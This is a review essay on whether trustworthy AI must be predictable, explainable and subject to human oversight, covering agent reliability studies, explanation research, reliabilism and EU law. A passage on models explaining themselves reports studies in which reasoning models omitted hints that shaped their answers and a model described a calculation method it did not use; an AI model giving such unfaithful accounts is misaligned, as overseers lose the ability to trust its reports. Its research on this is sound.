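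The case that control requires foresight is weaker. The paper uses "control" to mean the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour. People can do some of this without foreseeing what the system will do. A programmer who reads an AI's code before running it can reject bad code they didn't expect. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable. But the programmer has to recognise the mistake in time to act. When an agent issues refunds or deletes files on its own, people may notice an error too late to correct it, so control over such an agent does depend on foresight.

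Alignment means, roughly, that a system pursues what people intend or value. The paper argues that if alignment is about people's desires, interests or values, it involves anticipating whether a request will leave the user better off. That is a good reason to try to predict a system's effects on its users, but it doesn't show that users must be able to predict what an aligned system will do. A good adviser may do what is best for a client who could not have predicted the advice or its outcome.

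For liability, the paper relies on the legal idea that people are responsible for harm they could have foreseen and avoided. It proposes testing whether any available, diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the designers didn't. Foreseeability matters in negligence cases, but many legal systems also hold manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. There is also a moral objection. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that companies remain responsible for harm from their AI systems even when the systems don't behave as designed. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility because the car had decided for itself. Making liability depend on predictability could also reward companies for building systems that nobody can predict.

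The paper quotes the European guidelines, whose glossary includes predictability among the things a trusting person believes in. But people sometimes trust without good grounds for prediction. Ryan cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observes that people can trust someone with a mediocre record. Ryan's examples are amnesties and peace treaties, where the parties have already broken each other's trust. Trust requires some uncertainty, but someone who has no idea what will happen can hardly show that their trust is warranted.

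So predictability is not a precondition for all five in the same sense. It matters most to people who must decide in advance whether to use a system, particularly if they can't undo what it does.

### How well can anyone foresee success and failure?

The 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows why researchers began to worry. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. They estimated how difficult people would find each question and asked it in 15 wordings. All the models made more mistakes on harder questions, so difficulty helped predict errors. But the larger models and those trained to follow instructions still failed at some very easy questions, and with few exceptions, no level of difficulty was low enough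 for users to safely stop checking. Early models had often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, which human checkers frequently overlooked.

More recently, researchers have tried to predict whether a model will answer individual questions correctly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, defined 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. After checking the language model GPT-4o's ratings against those of five people, they used it to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, mostly from 0 to 5. They also placed AI models on the same scales. For example, a model's ability in logical reasoning is 4 if it has a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that demand level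 4 in logical reasoning and no more than level 4 on any other scale.

Comparing a model's abilities with a test's demands explains some puzzling results. One model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored about 4.2 to 4.5 on three kinds of reasoning. It answered 90.5% of the questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically require level 2 or less in these kinds of reasoning, but only 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, where demands reach levels 4 and 5. Both tests are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, but neither average alone would have predicted the other.

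For each of 15 models, the researchers then trained a predictor that used only a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of success on it. They judged the predictors by AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and so does knowing only the model's average score, because the average is the same for every question.

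The predictors averaged 0.84 on questions like those in their training data, 0.81 on unfamiliar kinds of task, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A rival method, a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question, also reached 0.84 on familiar material but fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks, according to the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues. The predictors' estimated probabilities were also accurate, differing from the real success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar material and 4 on new benchmarks.

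This is much better than relying on an average score, but a predictor with an AUROC of 0.75 still misranks one pair in four. The preprint also shows that the most accurate of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, became harder to predict on unfamiliar questions. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers partly attribute the weaker results for strong models to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge them. If so, predictors will need harder questions whenever models improve.

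Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a popular account of this work, gives an accuracy of about 88% for predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will answer correctly. The figure resembles the two models' AUROC values, 0.88 and 0.87, which are not percentages of correct predictions. If it is a percentage of correct predictions, it is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly and always predicting success would therefore have been right 71% of the time.

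All these questions were in text, and software could grade the answers. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as web browsers and databases, are a harder case. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents on 165 general tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another, τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. (They use "reliability" as an umbrella term for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, so they mean more by it than how often an agent succeeds.)

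They measured consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that succeeds all five times on a task, or fails all five, scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time can therefore score very differently. One that always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four scores 1, while one that completes every task three times out of five scores 0.04. The first agent resembles car A in that its owners can learn to avoid its failures, and the second resembles car E.

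Consistency was low across all the models. Agents that could do a task often failed to do it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over the two years, reliability as the researchers define it improved only slightly, although accuracy rose substantially.

They measured predictability by asking each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence after every task is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports don't show which tasks it failed. Recent models had generally become better at telling their successes from their failures in customer service, but they had not improved noticeably on GAIA, where some of the latest were worse.

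This is a narrow test of predictability. It relies on the agent's self-assessment, and an outside predictor might do better. The assessment also comes after the work is over, which is early enough to stop someone relying on a bad report but too late if the agent has already refunded the wrong customer. With only two benchmarks, one of them very small, the results may not carry over to other work. Still, *Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation of language models as tools for automating medical assessment, supports the same conclusion. It tested twelve models three times each, and several that would have ranked among the best on one run failed outright on another.

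Users learn from experience when a system is right and where it is weak, but an update can make that knowledge out of date. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe how this can happen without users noticing. The hospital's staff might have learned to double-check the scores of patients on beta-blockers. If an update corrects that error but introduces another for patients with kidney disease, staff will go on checking the wrong patients. The new version could make fewer mistakes overall and still be more dangerous for a while. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds, so that users hear about changes large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. They don't think developers should announce every change, which would overwhelm users, or stop updating, since a system that never changes stops fitting the world as it changes.

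### The predictably bad employer

The main objection to this conception of trustworthiness is that bad agents can be predictable too. Ryan discusses an example from the philosopher Potter in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Like the daydreaming employer, he is reliable but not trustworthy. If trust is simply a prediction about what another person will do, as some accounts hold, the women could trust him because his record is good. Ryan concludes that such accounts describe reliance and not trust.

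A better prediction, which a defender of predictability might say is all the women need, would not make the employer more trustworthy. His good record comes entirely from a time when the law was in force. If the women knew his motives, they would expect him to behave well as long as he fears punishment and badly once he doesn't, much as the owners of car A expect it to cope with straight roads but not very winding ones. Knowing this would help them decide when to look for another job, but it would also make it clearer that they shouldn't trust him.

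AI agents can present the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants.

The usual reply is that predictability is necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is compatible with this, because it also requires validity. That requirement rules out the car that always crashes, but not the employer, whose conduct is good and predictable as long as the law is in force. To exclude him, one has to ask why he behaves well, or how he would behave if nobody could punish him. The second question is still about prediction, but under conditions that his record doesn't cover. That question is worth asking about an AI agent too, whether or not machines can have the kind of motives that trust between people requires.

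Predictability seems necessary even for uses of AI that call for surprise. A brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. But its users still expect the ideas to be relevant, and would stop using the tool if it sometimes answered with abuse. They need to foresee the kind of result they will get, as the novice at chess can foresee her defeat without knowing the moves.

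Not every user needs to be able to predict what the system will do. Car A's passengers don't need to know about its weakness if the manufacturer does and has programmed the car not to drive on very winding roads. Similarly, the hospital's vendor could program its system to give no score for patients it tends to score inaccurately.

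## Must a trustworthy system be explainable?

Someone who can foresee a system's errors may still not know why it makes them, and many writers hold that nobody should trust a system until someone can explain it. European policy calls this demand explicability. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared six statements of principles for AI and found that most of the 47 principles they collected fitted the four principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. But all six statements also called for people to understand AI's decisions and hold someone to account for them, so Floridi and colleagues added explicability as a fifth principle. It combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

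Floridi and colleagues thought that explicability makes the other four principles possible. People must understand what AI is doing to society to tell whether it helps or harms. They must know how it would act in their place before they can sensibly let it decide. And they need some idea of why a bad outcome happened to hold anyone to account for it.

Only the last of these arguments does much to support intelligibility. A hospital can find out whether its triage system saves lives by comparing deaths with and without it, and can learn how the system would act in a doctor's place by trying it on past cases. Neither requires knowing how the system works. But when a patient dies, the hospital needs some idea of what went wrong to tell whether the vendor, the doctor or the person who entered the blood results was at fault.

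People can be accountable for using a system without understanding how it works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, though many can't explain how the scanners work. The comparison is limited because a doctor can ask an engineer who does understand them. By contrast, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of a team that studies the insides of language models, stated in 2025 that nobody really knows how such models work internally.

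### What people can know about a program

Some people distinguish transparency, explainability and interpretability differently from NIST. Many computer scientists call a system interpretable if people can follow its workings directly, as with a one-page scoring rule, and explainable if people can get an account of its outputs, perhaps from a second program.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency into three kinds, according to what someone knows about a program:

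- Functional transparency is knowing the rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it, because programmers add patches that make the model run but have no basis in theory.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out those rules. Cosmologists had long used two software packages, CLASS and CAMB, to calculate the same quantities. Only when they compared the results did they discover coding errors.
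- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data on a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

A program can have any of these without the others. Someone with a neural network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and enough patience could trace how every artificial neuron responds to a picture, but still might not know why the network classifies the picture as it does, or how much each neuron contributed. Hospital staff would be in much the same position if the vendor of their triage system gave them all its code.

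Creel sets aside opacity that results from secrecy or from the user's lack of training. Both matter in practice, but they have different remedies from opacity caused by a model's complexity. A court can order the vendor of a sepsis alarm to disclose its model, for example, but disclosure would not make a model with millions of weights simple enough to follow.

Developers therefore often leave the model as it is and add a second program to explain individual outputs. One such program, LIME, makes small changes to a case, records how the model's answers change, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model near that case. If a model diagnoses flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

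Another method measures how much each input influenced the result. Durán and Pozzi describe its use on a model that classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains. Only about 2% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes, so one might suspect that the model had penalised him for his origin. The method attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education. That may reassure someone worried about discrimination based on nationality, but it doesn't show that the classification was correct.

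### Why people want explanations

The philosopher Warren von Eschenbach argues in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021) that trust requires transparency, but doubts that current methods can make deep learning understandable to most people. The paper suggests working on the trustworthiness of the people and institutions around AI instead. If both points are right, most users will have to trust experts who understand the system on their behalf, as airline passengers do.

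Another argument for explainability is practical, namely that a model can pass its tests after learning something dangerous. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses a well-known example, a model that predicted risk for patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate because hospitals had been treating asthmatic patients more intensively, and they did well. A hospital that used the scores to decide who needed treatment would have withheld intensive care from patients whose good outcomes depended on it. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that researchers noticed the problem because a simpler model trained on the same data contained it as a readable rule. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed it, since the predictions matched what had happened.

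Explanations are especially useful when nobody can check the outputs any other way. At the Large Hadron Collider, according to Creel, software keeps about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second and discards the rest. Physicists can't go back to see whether the discarded data contained a discovery, so some described a plan to use less transparent software as "a nightmare".

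### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that medicine has never required an explanation of how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain, but they had good evidence that both drugs helped. Plausible theories, on the other hand, have led doctors to give treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, carefully testing how well a system performs matters more than explaining how it works.

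This is a persuasive argument against the claim that explanations are always necessary. A trial in which doctors used the pneumonia scores to allocate treatment could have exposed the problem with asthma, but only by harming patients, whereas reading the simpler model exposed it without harming anyone. Software also differs from drugs because an update can change a model after the trial, while aspirin's chemistry stays the same.

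In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), Scott Robbins argues that the demand for explicability is misdirected, because what needs justification is a decision, such as refusing a loan, rather than the system or person that made it. In his view, many uses of AI involve no decision that anyone needs justified. For those that do, the "catch" is that people can judge whether a model's reasons are acceptable only if they know which considerations ought to count, and if they know that, they could write the rules themselves without machine learning.

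Robbins's catch is weaker than it looks, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. A doctor couldn't list everything that makes a patient likely to deteriorate, but would object to a risk score that fell because the patient had asthma. This reply doesn't affect Robbins's other point. A refused borrower needs to know why the bank refused, which requires much less than explaining how the whole model works.

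*Trust in AI* (2022) argues more generally that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Its premise is that trust in an AI system comes down to concerns about its behaviour. People can gather evidence about behaviour by running the system on whatever inputs they like, so they don't need to see inside it, and seeing inside without running it is not enough. It concludes that being able to run the system at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust.

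Anyone who thinks trust depends on motives as well as conduct will reject the premise, and the example of the predictably bad employer suggests they are right to. Even if only behaviour matters, the sufficiency claim holds better in principle than in practice. Someone could have discovered how the pneumonia model treated asthma by adding asthma to a patient's record and watching the score fall, but only if they had thought to try it. *Trust in AI* acknowledges that interpretability can provide relevant evidence from fewer trials, and that it helps when people haven't fully specified what they want from a system. But users must then decide whether to trust the explanations, and a weak model that is easy to understand may deserve less trust than a strong, opaque one.

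### Justifying an output without looking inside

If explanations are not necessary, something else has to justify believing a system's outputs. The most developed proposal is computational reliabilism, which falls on the reliability side of the tension that Mehrotra and colleagues found in research on trustworthy AI. *Beyond Transparency* sets out a version in which a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system produced it. A system is reliable if most of its outputs are true or scientifically sound and it is also disposed to get things right across an appropriate range of cases, including new ones.

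Part of the motivation is an argument that transparency can't provide the justification on its own. Suppose a bank uses an opaque model, A, to judge borrowers, and a second program, P1, to explain A's judgements. P1 might ignore something that A relies on, or the bank might have designed it to give flattering explanations. Someone could check P1 by building another program, P2, to explain it, but the same doubts apply to P2, and so on. Durán and Pozzi call this the transparency regress. It could end with a program simple enough for people to inspect directly, but every layer must faithfully represent the one below it, and there may be so many layers that the exercise is useless. If it doesn't end that way, people must accept some explainer without justification.

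The bank can also stop the regress by testing P1. If P1 indicates that a borrower's income made the difference, the bank can change the income, run A again and see whether the judgement changes. Enough tests of this kind would give good grounds for believing P1 without a P2. The argument therefore shows that explanations of opaque models need outside evidence of their reliability, but not that they are worthless. The regress doesn't start with a one-page scoring rule that staff apply themselves, because there is no separate explainer to doubt.

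Some reliabilists have given transparency a role. Durán and Jongsma counted it among the signs of a reliable algorithm and called it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. In *Beyond Transparency*, by contrast, justification does not depend on revealing a system's internal workings.

How can anyone tell that a system is reliable without looking inside? Reliabilists rely on three kinds of evidence, which they call reliability indicators.

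The most familiar kind is technical performance: accuracy, error rates, the quality of the data, tests against known results and the history of similar methods. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, lacked it and gave patients massive overdoses of radiation. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and no independent safety mechanism stopped the machine when the software failed.

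Another kind, scientific practice, covers the expertise of the people who build and run the system, and how well the system fits established knowledge. Durán illustrates it with a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUROC of 0.954, which Durán treats as 95% accuracy, though the two measures are different. When they shuffled the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had evidently found some real pattern in the photographs. But the network had no connection to anything known about the causes of crime, and Durán concludes that nobody was justified in believing its classifications, however accurate they were.

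Finally, other people must scrutinise the system and its results. In 2020, scientists used the BenevolentAI system to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Other researchers warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses such as herpes. BenevolentAI's users agreed to be cautious with those patients, and further tests supported using the drug. On a reliabilist view, this debate helped justify believing the result.

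The face classifier supports reliabilism less than Durán suggests. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, two critics of misleading statistics, suspected that the network had only learned to detect smiles. Knowledge of criminology gives a reason to distrust the network, but an explanation, such as a picture showing which parts of the face influenced its classifications, might have immediately revealed what it was detecting.

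### Rare disasters and missing evidence

A system that is usually right will sometimes be badly wrong. If a cancer-detection system classifies 10,000 scans correctly and then misses one patient's tumour, its accuracy barely changes. But the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that such an error can be serious enough to remove any justification for relying on the system.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, launched in 1996 with guidance software that had worked on the earlier Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to store a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity in a 16-bit format that couldn't hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. The software was reliable by its record, but nobody would have been justified in using it for a second Ariane 5 flight.

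Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that people should first check whether a grave error was a fluke by running the system again under similar conditions. If the same error comes back, it is almost certainly systematic, which means something was wrong with the evidence of reliability. That evidence may have been inadequate for new conditions, as when a face-recognition system tested on bare faces is used on people in surgical masks. It may have been the wrong kind of evidence, as with the face classifier. Or it may have been incomplete. A system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman as misusing drugs because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers, and nobody had checked whether it could tell the difference.

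This is a sensible way to investigate an accident, but it doesn't fully answer Humphreys. Many programs always give the same output for the same input, so even an isolated error will recur whenever the same input does. A fluke can also kill a patient, just as a systematic error can. And to discover which evidence was inadequate or missing, people usually have to find out why the system failed, as the Ariane investigators did by examining what the software had done. So reliabilists may not need explanations while a system works, but they do after a serious failure.

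Another difficulty is that nobody ever has all the relevant evidence. The indicators that happen to be available therefore have too much influence on the verdict, a problem Durán and Pozzi call the "tyranny of the few". A hospital that has only the vendor's accuracy figures will judge the system by those. Reliabilists don't know how many indicators would be enough and have no general method for weighing one against another. Evidence from one place also may not apply in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the best judgement of local doctors.

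Even a justified belief in an algorithm's output doesn't settle how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that correctly detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups might say they were putting safety first. Explaining the algorithm would not settle their disagreement, which is about what risks a baby should bear.

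### A proof too long to read

When people can check an output directly, they don't need an explanation of the system or a record of its reliability. Suppose an AI writes a 10-million-line proof of a mathematical conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the computer finds no mistakes.

Philosophers have often contrasted algorithms with mathematical proofs, because a mathematician can go through a proof and see that each step is sound. Nobody could check a program of ten million lines this way, since at one line a minute for eight hours a day it would take about 57 years. Creel makes a similar point about computer-aided proofs, whose steps may each be open to inspection but could take longer than a lifetime to go through.

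Whether the theorem is true doesn't depend on how reliable the AI is. Even if 99 out of 100 of its attempted proofs had been wrong, this one would still be right, because the checker accepts only valid steps. People do have to trust the checker, but its core is small enough for experts to examine, and they can compare it with independently written checkers. People also have to understand the theorem well enough to see that the statement in Lean is the conjecture they care about, but they don't have to understand the AI or the 10 million lines.

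Few outputs are as easy to check. If a triage system advises that a patient can safely stay on the ward, no program can verify that advice when it is given, and waiting to see what happens may be fatal. For such outputs, people must depend on the system's reliability, an explanation, or their own judgement.

Mathematicians might still be dissatisfied with such a proof. Many want to understand why a theorem is true, even when they do not doubt that the proof is correct. This is a reason to want explanations even from a system whose outputs are certain to be right, so it supports valuing intelligibility for its own sake rather than as a condition of trust. Similarly, a bereaved family might want to know why a system ranked their father as it did, even if they accept that the ranking was reasonable.

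### Do explanations help the people who receive them?

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people accept an AI's good advice and reject its bad advice. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Participants who saw explanations were no more accurate overall than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

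In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues reported that doctors got a little more out of explanations. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. They deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

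| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

If explanations worked as intended, they would have helped most in the last row, by showing clinicians that the model was relying on the wrong information. They recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The cases were hypothetical, however. Highlighted images are also only one kind of explanation, and a better kind might help more.

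Explanations seem to help when they make advice easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, explanations that made a wrong answer easier to spot led people to accept fewer wrong answers. A highlighted X-ray doesn't make checking easier for a busy doctor, who still has to work out what the highlighted area means. The result also fits the imagined proof in Lean, which people could accept because a computer can easily check it, even if nobody found it illuminating.

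### When a model explains itself

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this is useful as an explanation only if it reflects what led to the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was added, the hint had very probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so users can't assume that a detailed account is a faithful one.

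The percentages may not apply to the newer models that have replaced these two. Still, a user who sees only the written reasoning can't tell whether it is faithful. The researchers could tell because they controlled the hints.

Looking inside a model can reveal the same mismatch. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one, rather than the process they had traced.

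Such tracing is laborious, and some researchers who study the insides of models have turned to more practical aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains that the team he leads at Google DeepMind now favours tasks that let it test whether its methods help with safety problems in current models.

Nobody can currently make the most capable AI systems completely intelligible. People can use partial explanations to find faults, provided that they test the explanations too. Whether a hospital should refuse an accurate system until better explanations are available is partly a question of values. Citizens' juries in Britain have preferred accuracy to explanation in medical cases.

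### The legal right to an explanation

European law requires much less than complete intelligibility. The leading case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too poor. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. One Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, and another asked the EU's highest court what the firm had to do.

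According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment in case C-203/22, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. One suitable way is to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, because it would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. The data-protection blog datenschutz notizen quotes the judgment as also requiring the information to be "easily accessible".

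The court evidently cares whether the customer can challenge the decision. Seeing code would not help her do that. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as a route to accountability, raises the same objection to the assumption that people who can see a system can understand and govern it. A flattering explanation would not help her either. According to the legal news service Mondaq, if Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer a result that differed from its actual profiling result, the firm must explain the procedure behind the actual result.

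Under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, companies can't refuse an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret. They must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. If those rules applied in the example of the woman with sepsis, a regulator or court could overrule a vendor that refused to disclose how its model worked. They might not apply there, because doctors decided which patients to see first.

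Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation of some decisions that people make with AI's help. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Like Robbins, the legislators applied the requirement to decisions, so a hospital could meet it without knowing what every weight in its triage model does. But it would have to know enough to describe what part the model's score played. The EU has largely postponed the chapter that determines which systems count as high-risk, so patients probably can't use this right before December 2027.

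## Must people keep the power to decide?

Many writers think an AI system deserves trust only if people keep the power to decide, which they usually call human agency. For these writers, giving a patient a clear explanation of a decision isn't enough if she had no say in it and nobody could have changed it. Human agency covers users, operators and whole societies, and a system can respect the agency of one while undermining that of another.

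Users take advice or information from a system, or just talk to it. They keep their agency if their beliefs and choices are still their own, free from manipulation and dependence. Operators run a system or act on its output, like the doctors who receive the triage scores. They keep their agency if they can stop the system or reject its output, and would know when to. A society exercises agency by choosing which decisions machines may make at all. Its agency depends on who handed a decision over and whether they can take it back.

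In the imagined hospital, any doctor might be able to overrule a triage score with one click, which is as much power as an operator could want. But after a few years, doctors might depend on the system so much that, without a score, they could no longer judge who needs intensive care. And perhaps nobody asked the people who live near the hospital whether software should help ration its beds.

### Delegation that people can take back

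Floridi and colleagues, who made autonomy one of their five principles for AI, propose a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. People can delegate the others if they have a strong enough reason, such as better results, but they must be able to take back any decision they delegate, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Floridi and colleagues propose this because people often give decisions to AI willingly, whereas patients usually lose autonomy against their will, for example when illness leaves them unable to decide about their treatment.

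Under this model, people can exercise agency by delegating. Someone who sets an alarm clock gives up control over when she wakes, but she chose that constraint. AI could help people keep their resolutions in the same way. It could also erode their self-determination if they gradually changed their habits to suit the software without choosing to.

The model is weakest where it requires only that people can override a delegation "in principle". A pilot can take back control only if she can still fly, and Floridi and colleagues themselves warn that a loss of skill in aviation or medical diagnosis could be dangerous if AI fails. A hospital that had used its triage system for ten years might have a working off switch but no nurses who remembered how to triage patients without it. To keep the delegation reversible, the hospital would have to keep training people for work they rarely do, which would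 cost some of the money the system was supposed to save.

People also sometimes delegate because they don't want to be able to change their minds. A gambler may ask a casino to bar him, and the ban would be useless if he could lift it whenever he felt like playing. A defender of the model could reply that he should be able to lift it after a delay, when he has had time to think. That seems right, but it means that a delegation can count as reversible even if the person can't reverse it immediately.

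It is also unclear which people should have this power. Passengers have to rely on the pilot to switch off the autopilot. In the hospital, managers choose the system, doctors can overrule it, and patients bear the consequences. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that the power to decide is unequally distributed. They recommend that the public help decide, in a continuing debate with government and industry, which tasks nobody should delegate to AI. That would give the public some say in what society delegates, though a government could still ignore their views.

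### In the loop, on the loop or in command

The European Commission's 2019 guidelines name three forms of human oversight:

- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. The guidelines accept that this is often neither possible nor desirable.
- With a human on the loop, people can intervene while designing the system, and they monitor it while it runs.
- With a human in command, people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it, if at all.

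A doctor who confirms each triage recommendation is in the loop. A supervisor who watches for odd patterns in the scores is on the loop, and a hospital board that allows the system on ordinary wards but not in the emergency department is in command. A bank that automatically blocks suspicious card payments has nobody in the loop, because payments arrive too fast for a person to check each one. The bank is still in command if it can change its blocking rules or switch the system off.

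Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed it along with the other rules for those systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the official text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do and interpret its output correctly. As *Article 14 human oversight* quotes the Act, they must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

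The Act's human oversight requirements are meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the Act as referring in particular to risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight is therefore largely a backstop to those requirements. Article 14 doesn't mention autonomy as an aim in its own right, and in this respect it is closer to NIST's framework than to the 2019 guidelines.

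Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A doctor with three minutes for each patient will probably follow the system's score even if the vendor has warned her about the bias, and only the hospital can give her more time.

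### Can operators tell when to overrule a system?

Governments began to require human oversight before they had much evidence that it worked. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines. Another 14 emphasised that officials could use their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

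Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects anyone. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official rubber-stamp them. Officials who do have discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the policies defined meaningful involvement.

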